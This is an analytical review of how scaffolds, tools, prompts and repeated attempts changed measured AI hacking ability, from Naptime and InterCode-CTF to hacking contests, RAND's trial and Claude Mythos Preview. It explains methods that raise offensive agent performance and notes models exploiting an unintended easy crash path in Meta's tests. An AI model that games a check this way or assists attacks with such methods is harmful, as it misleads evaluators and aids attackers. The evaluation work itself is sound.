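The score of 0.20 overstates how well the original prompt worked. Glazunov and Brand found that every solution it produced in their runs earned only half a point, because the model had changed the number without getting it into the right range. To do that, the model only had to guess a text length within a window of four characters. A score of 0.20 therefore means half marks on about 40% of the challenges and no full solutions. Glazunov and Brand expected the score from such guesses to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed. With 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo therefore went from fully solving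 none of the buffer overflow challenges to solving all of them.

It is less clear which part of Naptime produced the gain. Glazunov and Brand didn't report a run in which the model could reason but had no tools, or one in which it had Python but no debugger. Dropping the JSON rule might have been enough to produce a good part of the gain, and so might letting the model use a script to count to 92.

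For the same reason, the result doesn't show that tools matter more in hacking than in other work. METR's best scaffold raised GPT-4's score on general tasks by only 8 points, but METR's simplest scaffold already let the model run commands and Python code, far more than Meta's test had started with.

### Memory corruption and an easy way out

The other headline result was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption. The 0.76 was GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 attempts, but the 0.24 matches Mistral Small's score in Meta's test, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16. Glazunov and Brand had also tried to test Mistral's models, but left them out because they couldn't get Naptime to work reliably with Mistral's interface.

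Later accounts left out these distinctions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* gave 0.24 as the starting point for GPT-4 Turbo's result. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) attributed the rise from 24% to 76% to agent design. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, called the figures success rates and credited "straightforward agent modifications". None of the three mentions the 20 attempts or the change of model.

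Part of the rise came from a change to the test. Glazunov and Brand compiled the programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it detects an invalid use of memory. They wanted crashes to be easier to reproduce, but the tool also made the challenges easier. With Meta's prompt and one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32. The published example originally required overflowing the first buffer so that the second contained exactly four As. GPT-4's string of 40 As probably wouldn't have reached the second buffer, but with AddressSanitizer any overflow was enough.

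When both set-ups had the tool, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.32 to 0.36 with one attempt and from 0.42 to 0.76 with 20 attempts.

When Glazunov and Brand looked through the results, they found that some of the programs had a much easier solution than Meta had intended. These programs contained a function for reading hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F), and any other character made it crash. A model could therefore succeed by entering almost anything, without finding the planted bug. They removed the faulty check and ran the tests again:

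| Memory corruption, corrected | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest score, at 0.58. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell 21 points in Naptime but only 10 with Meta's prompt, so the easy solution had helped the better-equipped agent more. Automatic checking could not prevent this, because the controller could confirm that a program had crashed but not that the model had found the right bug.

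Two of the four models did slightly worse in Naptime with one attempt, though differences this small may be chance. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with a single Naptime attempt of up to 16 steps, the same as with 20 answers to Meta's prompt. On these challenges, the tools gave no clear advantage over guessing until the model could use them repeatedly. GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt was no higher after 20 attempts than after 10, while its Naptime score was still rising slowly.

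Repeated attempts had limits in Naptime too. GPT-4 Turbo still hadn't solved 45% of the challenges after 20 attempts, so its average success rate of 32% per attempt evidently came from solving some challenges fairly often and many others almost never.

More computing time would have raised some of the scores further. On the uncorrected tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 attempts of 16 steps each. With 32 steps per attempt it scored 0.76, the same as GPT-4 Turbo with 16. With 40 attempts of 16 steps, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.67 and Pro scored 0.68. Glazunov and Brand hadn't tried very hard to find the best settings, since a high score on this benchmark wasn't their main aim.

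### One missing sentence

On buffer overflow, the weaker models seemed to benefit little from the tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 2 points with 20 attempts, and Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.26, while the two stronger models were close to perfect. Glazunov and Brand suggested that a model needs some minimum ability to benefit from Naptime. It has to look up the code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result, and small models struggled to do all this reliably in one attempt.

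Glazunov and Brand saw another possible reason in the transcripts. Meta hadn't told the model in its prompt that it had to exploit a flaw to get full marks, and neither had they. They added a sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to make the program output a score of 1.0. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts then rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly but gave no score for it.

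Most of Flash's failures in the first table seem to have happened because the prompt hadn't made the task clear. Without this experiment, a reader would probably have concluded that Flash was too weak to use the tools. Project Zero had set out to correct a test that underrated models, but with its first prompt it underrated Flash by 46 points. The memory corruption results also count against a general rule that weak models gain little, because on the corrected tests Flash gained more from Naptime than any of the other three models, with both one attempt and 20. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo fits the rule on both kinds of test, and the missing sentence may have lowered its buffer overflow score too.

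### Solving a challenge and finding a flaw

By Meta's standard, reliably solving the buffer overflow tests should have signaled a breakthrough. But Glazunov and Brand, who look for such flaws professionally, described what the models could now do as "admittedly rather basic" vulnerability research. Every challenge contains a bug that the model can reach through the program's input. In a large piece of software, a researcher first has to find a promising place to look and work out what an attacker could control. Glazunov and Brand compared solving the challenges to a limited use of fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one causes a crash. They thought models still had to improve substantially before such tools would make much difference to a security researcher's daily work.

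Google and Meta more or less agreed about the practical danger in mid-2024. Meta was probably right that existing models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence, but its buffer overflow scores were poor evidence for this. They were close to zero for a model that could solve every challenge with the right tools and enough attempts. A later model that was dangerous in practice might also have scored badly if it had to answer immediately and without tools. Glazunov and Brand gave the risk of missing such a breakthrough as a reason to change the method.

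### Meta's later versions

Meta responded about a month later in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), acknowledging that Naptime had significantly improved performance through tools and repeated steps. Meta explained that its own test had used zero-shot prompting (a plain request without worked examples) and said it planned to explore tools and agents in future work.

In the meantime, Wan and colleagues used the same kind of test to assess Llama 3 405B, which Meta was about to release. It beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%, and they concluded that it had no breakthrough ability to exploit software. But Naptime had shown that GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt was far too low on buffer overflow, so the comparison did not establish what Llama could do with a debugger. This mattered more for Llama than for a model that stayed on its developer's servers, because Meta published the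 weights and anyone with enough computing power could build a scaffold for it.

Wan and colleagues also tested whether Llama could attack one machine from another by issuing commands over several steps. It never exploited a vulnerability in 85 runs. They hadn't tried more advanced prompting methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, and they acknowledged that users who put more work into prompts, fine-tuning or an agent framework might get better results. They still rated the risk of successful autonomous attacks as low because the model showed so little ability in the test.

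The next version, CyberSecEval 4, added AutoPatchBench, a test of agents' defensive skill (Meta, 2025). It measures how well AI systems can repair 136 flaws that fuzzing found in real C and C++ software. These flaws are much closer to real security work than Meta's 100-line programs, but a repair test doesn't show whether a model can find or exploit a flaw.

The exploitation tests remained part of the suite. Meta's *Vulnerability Exploitation*, a guide to running them, still describes a procedure in which a script feeds the model's solution to the program and scores the result. It doesn't mention a debugger or a second try after an error. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval_2*, the UK institute's version, was still receiving updates in early 2026 and runs each exploitation challenge four times by default. Newer models can often reason privately before they answer, so a bare prompt probably holds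 them back less than it did GPT-4 Turbo. Testers would still have to add a debugger themselves to find out what such a model could do with one.

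## Hacking challenges retested with better agents, 2024 to 2026

Project Naptime added tools to a test that had none, so the tools were almost certain to help. InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking exercises, is a better test of how much agent design can add, because the model had a working command line from the start. Even so, the best published score rose from 40% in 2023 to 95% at the end of 2024.

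### From 40% to 95%

*Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) uses 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high school students. In one of them, the agent has to search a copy of a disk for the file that contains the flag. At each turn it runs a command in Bash (the standard Linux command line) or Python and reads the output. The tasks are not hard for people, and two of the researchers, both with basic security skills, needed 3.5 minutes on average. GPT-4, with one attempt of ten turns at each task, solved 40. It either found the flag within a few turns or tended to repeat its commands with small adjustments. Yang and colleagues concluded that language agents had some security knowledge but could not carry out multi-step tasks without further work.

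In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the benchmark in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their best result came from Gemini Ultra 1.0 with a Bash shell, which solved 24 of 81 tasks, just under 30%. They excluded some tasks, mostly ones that need internet access. The paper's main text mentions 19 exclusions and its appendix 26, according to *InterCode*, Inspect Evals' guide to a later version of the benchmark.

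Abramovich and colleagues published *EnIGMA* in September 2024. Most scaffolds run a command, wait for it to finish and return the output, so they don't work with a debugger, which stays open and waits for instructions. EnIGMA let the model use interactive programs, including a debugger and a tool for exchanging messages with a server. It solved 72 of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, add that EnIGMA had a budget of $3 per task and that agents of this kind did well only with leading commercial models.

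Three months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built an agent that solved 81 of 85 tasks without interactive tools. They described it in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*.

| Test | Model | Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | Bash and Python, 10 turns, one attempt | 40 of 100 |
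| Google DeepMind, March 2024 | Gemini Ultra 1.0 | Bash | 24 of 81 |
| *EnIGMA*, September 2024 | A leading commercial model | Interactive tools, $3 per task, one attempt | 72 of 100 |
| Palisade, December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | Bash and Python, 30 turns, five attempts | 81 of 85 |

### Palisade's plain agent

Palisade first tried an agent that listed the available files, wrote a plan and followed it, planning again before turn 6. This agent beat the original, but ReAct, a loop of acting and reading the result, did better still. In Palisade's version of ReAct, the model wrote down a thought before each command.

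The final agent combined ReAct and planning. GPT-4o worked through the task using ReAct for up to 30 turns, and before turn 12 the reasoning model o1-preview reviewed the work so far and wrote a plan. The agent often solved a task in one or two turns, before the plan was written, so the plan mainly gave it a fresh look at the hard tasks.

Many of the other changes came from reading logs. Agents had often found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it. The original agent had shown the model only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each output, so Palisade gave the model the full history and up to 3,500 characters per output. It also installed missing programs that the model had tried to use, and made the model put its commands in a fixed format. METR would probably have called several of these problems spurious failures.

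Palisade also built a much more elaborate agent, which tried five possible commands at each step and kept the two most promising lines of attack. It did no better than the simpler agent.

Because the method was simple, earlier testers had no good excuse for missing the 95% result, and an attacker would not have needed unusual skill to reach it. Palisade spent about five weeks on the work, used prompting methods that other researchers had already published, and rented models that were available to any OpenAI customer. Anyone worried about criminals using GPT-4o would have had to assume that criminals could do the same.

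Palisade also argued from its result that EnIGMA's interactive tools are unnecessary for strong performance. That is probably true of InterCode-CTF, but the benchmark has few of the tasks where such tools would matter most. Only four of its 100 tasks involve exploiting a flaw in a compiled program, and Palisade's 85 include just one of them.

### What the agent contributed

GPT-4o provides the cleanest comparison because Palisade ran it on the same 85 tasks in both the old agent and the new one. In the old agent, it solved 26 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. In the new agent, with GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 with five attempts, which is 36 more tasks (42 percentage points) than the old agent solved with ten.

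Extra attempts helped less. Allowing the old agent ten attempts instead of one let it solve 17 more tasks, a gain of 20 percentage points. Using o1-preview for planning added only two solved tasks.

With the old agent, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks, while the older GPT-4 solved 40. A tester with only that agent would have reported that GPT-4o was worse at hacking. Petrov and Volkov later described Palisade's work as a rise from 40% to 92% with GPT-4o, but the 40% was GPT-4's score, and GPT-4o had started from about 30%.

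Palisade excluded 15 tasks, of which 12 needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required vision and one had an outdated answer. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in both the original test and Palisade's rerun, so the exclusions raised its score from 40% to 47%. If all 15 count as failures, Palisade's score falls from 95% to 81%.

The comparison with EnIGMA is less clear. EnIGMA solved at most 72 of Palisade's 85 tasks, so Palisade's agent was ahead by at least nine tasks. But Palisade's agent had five attempts at each task and EnIGMA had one, which could explain a lead of that size.

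Palisade also changed its final agent in one way at a time to see which parts mattered:

| Change | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
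| GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 |

None of these changes comes close to undoing the gain. The fixed command format mattered most among the changes to the agent, which may also be why GPT-4o had done so badly in the old one. Differences of two or three tasks could easily be chance, since Palisade noticed that an agent often solved a task in one run and failed it in the next. Palisade didn't test removing ReAct, which it considered its most significant improvement, or going back to the short history or a single attempt.

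Memorisation is another possible explanation, because picoCTF's challenges and solutions are public. Palisade's agents sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other tasks. When Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, the agent got nine right, but seven of those tasks seemed simple enough to solve in a turn or two. Palisade couldn't determine how much of the benchmark the models had seen. However, any answers GPT-4o had memorised were available to it in both agents, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the jump from 43 to 79.

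OpenAI had found much less ability in the same model. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level challenges with ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. Palisade wrote that its results contradicted this. The tasks were different, and about a third of Palisade's were "general skills" exercises, which OpenAI's set did not include. But both sets included reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and cryptography, and Palisade's agent solved 39 of 41 tasks in those two categories. OpenAI also reported that the model sometimes failed because it printed large files that filled its context window, which Palisade's limit on output length would have prevented.

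### Smaller models and harder tasks

Attackers can make similar gains with a model they run themselves. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 36 of the InterCode tasks. The model solved 58% with one attempt and more than 81% with less than $36 of computing time. The best method was to have the model read the record of its latest failed attempt and rewrite its own prompt before trying again.

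This gain includes the benefit of extra attempts, which an attacker doesn't always get. Someone studying a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords may allow only one serious try. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate risk estimates for the two situations.

Fine-tuning also raised scores. Zhuo and colleagues trained models on simulated hacking attempts, in which one language model played the hacker and another, with access to a published solution, played the computer. Qwen3-32B's score on 91 InterCode tasks rose from 65.9% to 82.4%, with the same scaffold and one attempt each time. Its score rose from 4.7% to 13.5% on university-level challenges and from 5.0% to 17.5% on professional ones. Training roughly tripled the scores on these harder sets, but the model still failed most of the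 tasks. A model could therefore score 95% on InterCode-CTF and still be a fairly poor hacker by professional standards.

By early 2026, models could solve most of the easy tasks with an ordinary set-up. Inspect Evals reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.6% of 78 tasks in February and GPT-5.1 solved 89.7%, using a standard agent that allowed up to three submissions. The task sets and rules differ slightly from Palisade's, but the scores are close to what GPT-4o had reached with Palisade's agent in 2024. Five weeks of work on the older model had shown testers roughly what much later models would do with little help.

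Published challenges may also overstate an agent's ability because the model may remember their solutions, a problem that live contests avoid. In *CTFusion* (2026), EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 solved 19.4% of an archive of university contest challenges but only 9.7% of those in live contests, with three attempts in both cases. The live challenges may have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

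### Two open competitions

In March 2025, Palisade invited other people to try their own agents in live contests. Petrov and Volkov call this crowdsourced elicitation, in which teams compete for prizes from the organiser by getting the best performance out of AI.

The first contest, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade ran it with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking competitions. The 20 challenges covered cryptography and reverse engineering, and agents could solve all of them on their own machines. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its December agent would solve about half, but that agent solved 14. Four of the seven agents in Petrov and Volkov's results solved 19. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five out of eight did.

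The best agent, from a team called CAI, came 20th, in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. According to Hack The Box, 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so 20th was the highest possible place for a team that missed one. The agents that solved 19 were ranked by speed. Anthropic's entry, Claude, came 30th after the researcher in charge started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

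The amount of preparation made surprisingly little difference. CAI's team spent about 500 hours on its agent. Another entrant spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code, and Palisade entered Claude Code with little more than a prompt for hacking contests. Each of the three solved 19 challenges. The contest was too easy to show whether CAI's extra work had produced a stronger agent or only a faster one.

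Cyber Apocalypse, a week later, was harder and much bigger, with 8,129 teams and 62 challenges. Only two AI teams took part, entering four agents in total. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th, roughly in the top 10% of all teams and the top 21% of those that solved at least one. Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Palisade had spent months showing that weak scaffolds hide ability, but its own agents had the same problem because their software wasn't designed to connect to other machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required.

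CAI's rank of 859th also needs correcting. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that CAI was in 22nd place when its developers switched it off after three hours, while the contest went on for days. It might have finished well above 859th if left running, but 22nd is too generous an estimate, since agents tend to start fast and then slow down. In a later contest on industrial systems, CAI led after seven hours and finished sixth. In a contest held by Airbnb, Claude was fourth after an hour and 39th at the end.

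Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate a time horizon. They found that agents had a 50% chance of solving tasks that took the top 1% of human teams about 1.3 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives this figure as 78 minutes. In their abstract, they write that agents can "reliably" solve challenges that take a median participant an hour or less, but "reliably" overstates a 50% chance.

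The human times are also rough. Hack The Box starts the clock when someone first opens a challenge and stops it when they submit the flag, so time spent eating or working on another challenge would count, making the horizon too long. CAI's early exit and Palisade's unsuitable agents would make it too short. The estimate seems precise enough to distinguish an hour from a day, but probably not one hour from two.

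### Prizes or in-house testing

Petrov and Volkov propose open contests, or "elicitation bounties", to supplement testing by companies and government institutes. AISI argued for a second team of testers, and an open contest extends that idea by bringing in many teams with different habits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolding to get better hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had measured. Contests also supply new challenges and hundreds of human results for comparison, which would be expensive to collect otherwise.

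The price of $7,500 is misleading, though. The startup CAI put in 500 hours, so it would have earned $15 an hour if it had won the entire prize pool. It took part for other reasons, and a government that wanted results every few months couldn't count on teams having such reasons. Palisade invited nine other startups that build hacking agents, expecting them to want the publicity, but none accepted. CAI contacted Palisade without an invitation. Groups with the best private tools may have good commercial reasons to keep them private, and criminals certainly have reasons to hide theirs.

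A company's own staff can test a model before its release, fine-tune it freely and use a version without refusals, which outsiders usually can't do. An in-house team can also keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold. In Palisade's contests, the model, the agent and the hours of work all varied, so the rankings show that earlier expectations were too low but not why. Bounties seem most useful as a check on in-house results. If an outside team beats the company's score with the same public model, the company's tests understated what the model can do.

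Ranking agents against people is also getting harder. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that NeuroGrid, a later Hack The Box contest, attracted 156 AI teams, but people could supervise the agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 33 of the top 100 teams in another Hack The Box contest had an AI agent. A place in the top 10% therefore no longer means that an agent beat 90% of unaided human teams.

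By the autumn of 2025, a model could achieve a strong result with very little elicitation. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in three contests. They either pasted challenges into ChatGPT with a prompt of a few lines or used Codex, and when a solution failed, they showed the model the error message. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams in one of the year's most prestigious contests, one place behind a team that ranked third in the world. Claude had solved nothing in two other elite contests that April. The models, contests and set-ups all differ, but GPT-5 probably did better in large part because it was a much better model.

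### RAND's two tests of the same challenges

The research institute RAND produced the sharpest contrast by testing one set of challenges twice. The UK's AI Security Institute had commissioned it to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

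Each of the three challenges was a chain of steps that made up a complete attack. On the easiest, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. The effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. Participants had eight hours, but almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI. Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half of them met at least one, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

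RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when processes hung. In at least one run, the model had a head start because it used progress that a different model had left on the target machine.

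RAND changed the set-up as well as the model between the trial and the retest, although Sperisen and colleagues present the difference as one between the AI of 2025 and that of April 2026. In the trial, a person had to understand the chatbot's advice, type in the commands and describe what happened, whereas in the retest the model ran the commands and read the output itself. The users also changed. RAND's own researchers ran Claude Code in the retest, so the conclusion that any novice who can install it could do the same is plausible but untested.

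Other results suggest that each of these changes could matter a good deal. In the 2025 picoCTF contest, Anthropic found that Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher relayed information through a chat window, and did far better with direct access to a Linux system full of security tools. But Reworr and colleagues had used GPT-5 through ChatGPT to solve challenges that fewer than a tenth of human teams could solve. Chatbots of that generation could evidently do advanced work if the user knew what to paste in and when to ask again.

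RAND could have separated the effect of the model from that of the set-up by running Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, which was already available when the trial began. If the older model had also solved the harder challenges, that would have shown that an agent could already carry out attacks in 2025 that the trial's participants failed at. If it had failed, most of the change would have come from the newer models. At the prices RAND paid for the retest, this test would probably have cost less than a day of one participant's time.

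## Finding flaws in real software, from Big Sleep to Claude Mythos Preview

Unlike a hacking exercise, real software may have no serious flaw left to find, and nobody knows in advance which of its thousands of files to check. By November 2024, Google's Project Zero had nevertheless used Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine.

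### Starting from an old flaw

Big Sleep ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models in the Naptime tests. The team had the model study flaws that developers had already fixed and look for similar mistakes elsewhere, as attackers often do. In an explanation Willison quotes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, the team says an earlier fix gives the model a definite idea to check and makes the task much less open-ended. Big Sleep found a new flaw in SQLite, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release.

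Fuzzers had already tested SQLite heavily without finding this flaw. The team argued that fuzzing was not catching variants of old flaws. But it thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep, according to a passage quoted by Hasnain, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. The existing fuzzers may therefore have missed the flaw because of how people set them up, much as a weak scaffold can make a model miss one.

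The SQLite flaw was one success, and the team called its results highly experimental. About a year later, Big Sleep's public list included more than 70 flaws found in SQLite, FFmpeg, curl, Redis and other projects, according to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A list of successes doesn't show how many flaws a system missed. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, could measure this because its organisers had planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects. Teams had to build systems that found and repaired flaws without human help. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the final, in August 2025, covered 54 million lines of code. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists an input that reproduces the crash as the required proof of a flaw.

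By DARPA's figures, the seven finalists found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. A flaw counted if any team found it, so each individual system may have found well under 86%. CyberScoop reported 77% when DARPA first announced the results. Both percentages are consistent with 54 flaws found, first out of 70 and later out of 63, so the organisers probably removed some flaws from the total. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. An average task cost about $152.

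CyberSecAI's *AIxCC Finalists and Tools Comparison* reports that some finalists added language models to traditional program analysis, such as fuzzing and static analysis (examining code without running it), while others built their systems around the models. The rise from 37% to 86% can't show how much these combinations contributed, because the teams also had another year to work, newer models and different flaws to find.

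### One researcher and o3

In May 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan reported using OpenAI's o3, with no scaffold or tools, to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel (Heelan, 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*). The flaw was in a file-sharing server and appears only when separate connections share an object in a particular way. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, quotes Heelan as knowing of no earlier public discussion of a language model finding a flaw of this kind.

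Heelan chose which code to show the model, which is part of the work a scaffold might otherwise do. The selected code came to about 12,000 lines, according to Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*.

The model was also unreliable. Intruder's *CVE-2025-37899* reports that o3 succeeded in 8 of 100 runs in a benchmark on a different, known flaw. At that rate, a tester who tried three times would see only failures 78% of the time, and would need 28 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. Irregular puts the ratio of real findings to false alarms in Heelan's search at about 1 to 50. An expert looking for a flaw in the Linux kernel can work through that many reports, but a volunteer maintainer who receives them unsorted probably can't.

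### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair important software before others had such a model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outsiders could check very few of these findings, because more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

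The scaffold was simple. Mythos ran in Claude Code on an isolated machine with the project's source code and received a one-paragraph prompt to find a flaw. It could run the program and use a debugger to test its ideas. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and separate agents then started on different files. At the end, another agent checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

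Anthropic ran this about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings.

Anthropic had used the same scaffold in earlier searches, so a better scaffold doesn't explain why Mythos did better than Anthropic's older models. Carlini and colleagues also compare Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, in two tests. In the first, each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Opus caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest of five severity levels, and Mythos caused 595. At the most severe level, Mythos caused ten and Opus caused none. In the second, the models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into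 working attacks, or exploits. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times.

### Epoch AI's review

These comparisons suggest a much larger gain in exploiting flaws than in finding them, and an outside review of the public evidence reached a similar conclusion in June. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement in simulated network attacks.

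Some sceptics had thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this disagreement partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos and partly to benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI had no comparable benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations recorded. The count exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many more flaws with that much extra spending. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already good at it. Epoch AI expects the practical gain to come mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

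Users' accounts are mixed on that last point. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW found that Mythos was extremely powerful for auditing source code but sometimes overstated a flaw's practical importance.

The sceptics' best-known example is a scan of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Other AI tools had already examined curl, and Mythos produced only five reports. One was a real flaw of low severity, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, others credited curl's robust security for the short list. The scan can't show which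 explanation is right, because nobody knows how many serious flaws curl still had.

### Retesting the same flaws with other models

If older or smaller models could have found the Mythos flaws with a good harness, earlier tests had underrated those models. Several groups tested this within weeks, mostly on two of the flaws. One, in the FreeBSD operating system, is a missing length check, similar to the buffer overflows in Meta's tests. The other, in OpenBSD, is harder to see because it depends on several conditions that look harmless on their own. The groups' tests differed most in how much they narrowed down where the model had to look.

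Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, gave the models the most help. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he showed small or cheap models only the function that contained the flaw. For FreeBSD, the prompt also explained the function's role and which value came from the network. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, criticises this in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) as handing over the needle without the haystack. Semgrep tested five models with a plain prompt, first on the whole file and then on the single function.

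Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a set-up between these two. Vidoc chose the file, but the model divided it into parts, and a separate agent examined each part and could look up other files. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) also supplied the right file, along with tools for reading and searching the code. For a second test, described in *System Over Model*, Fort built a simple scanner in which a cheap model writes a briefing on a file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times.

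| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The function, with an explanation for FreeBSD | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep, function | The function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 8 of 8 runs each | Opus 4.6, 1 of 8 in full; GPT-5.4, 0 of 8 |
| Vidoc | The file, which the model divided into parts | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 3 of 3 each | Opus 4.6, 3 of 3; GPT-5.4, 0 of 3 |
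| Fort, second test | The file and a briefing by the model | GPT-5.4, 3 of 3; five cheaper models, 10 of 15 | Not reported |
| David and Gervais | The file and tools for reading code | GPT-5.5, 3 of 3 | GPT-5.5, 0 of 3 |
| Semgrep, file | The file | GPT-5.4, 2 of 8; Opus 4.6, 0 of 8 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 0 of 8 each |

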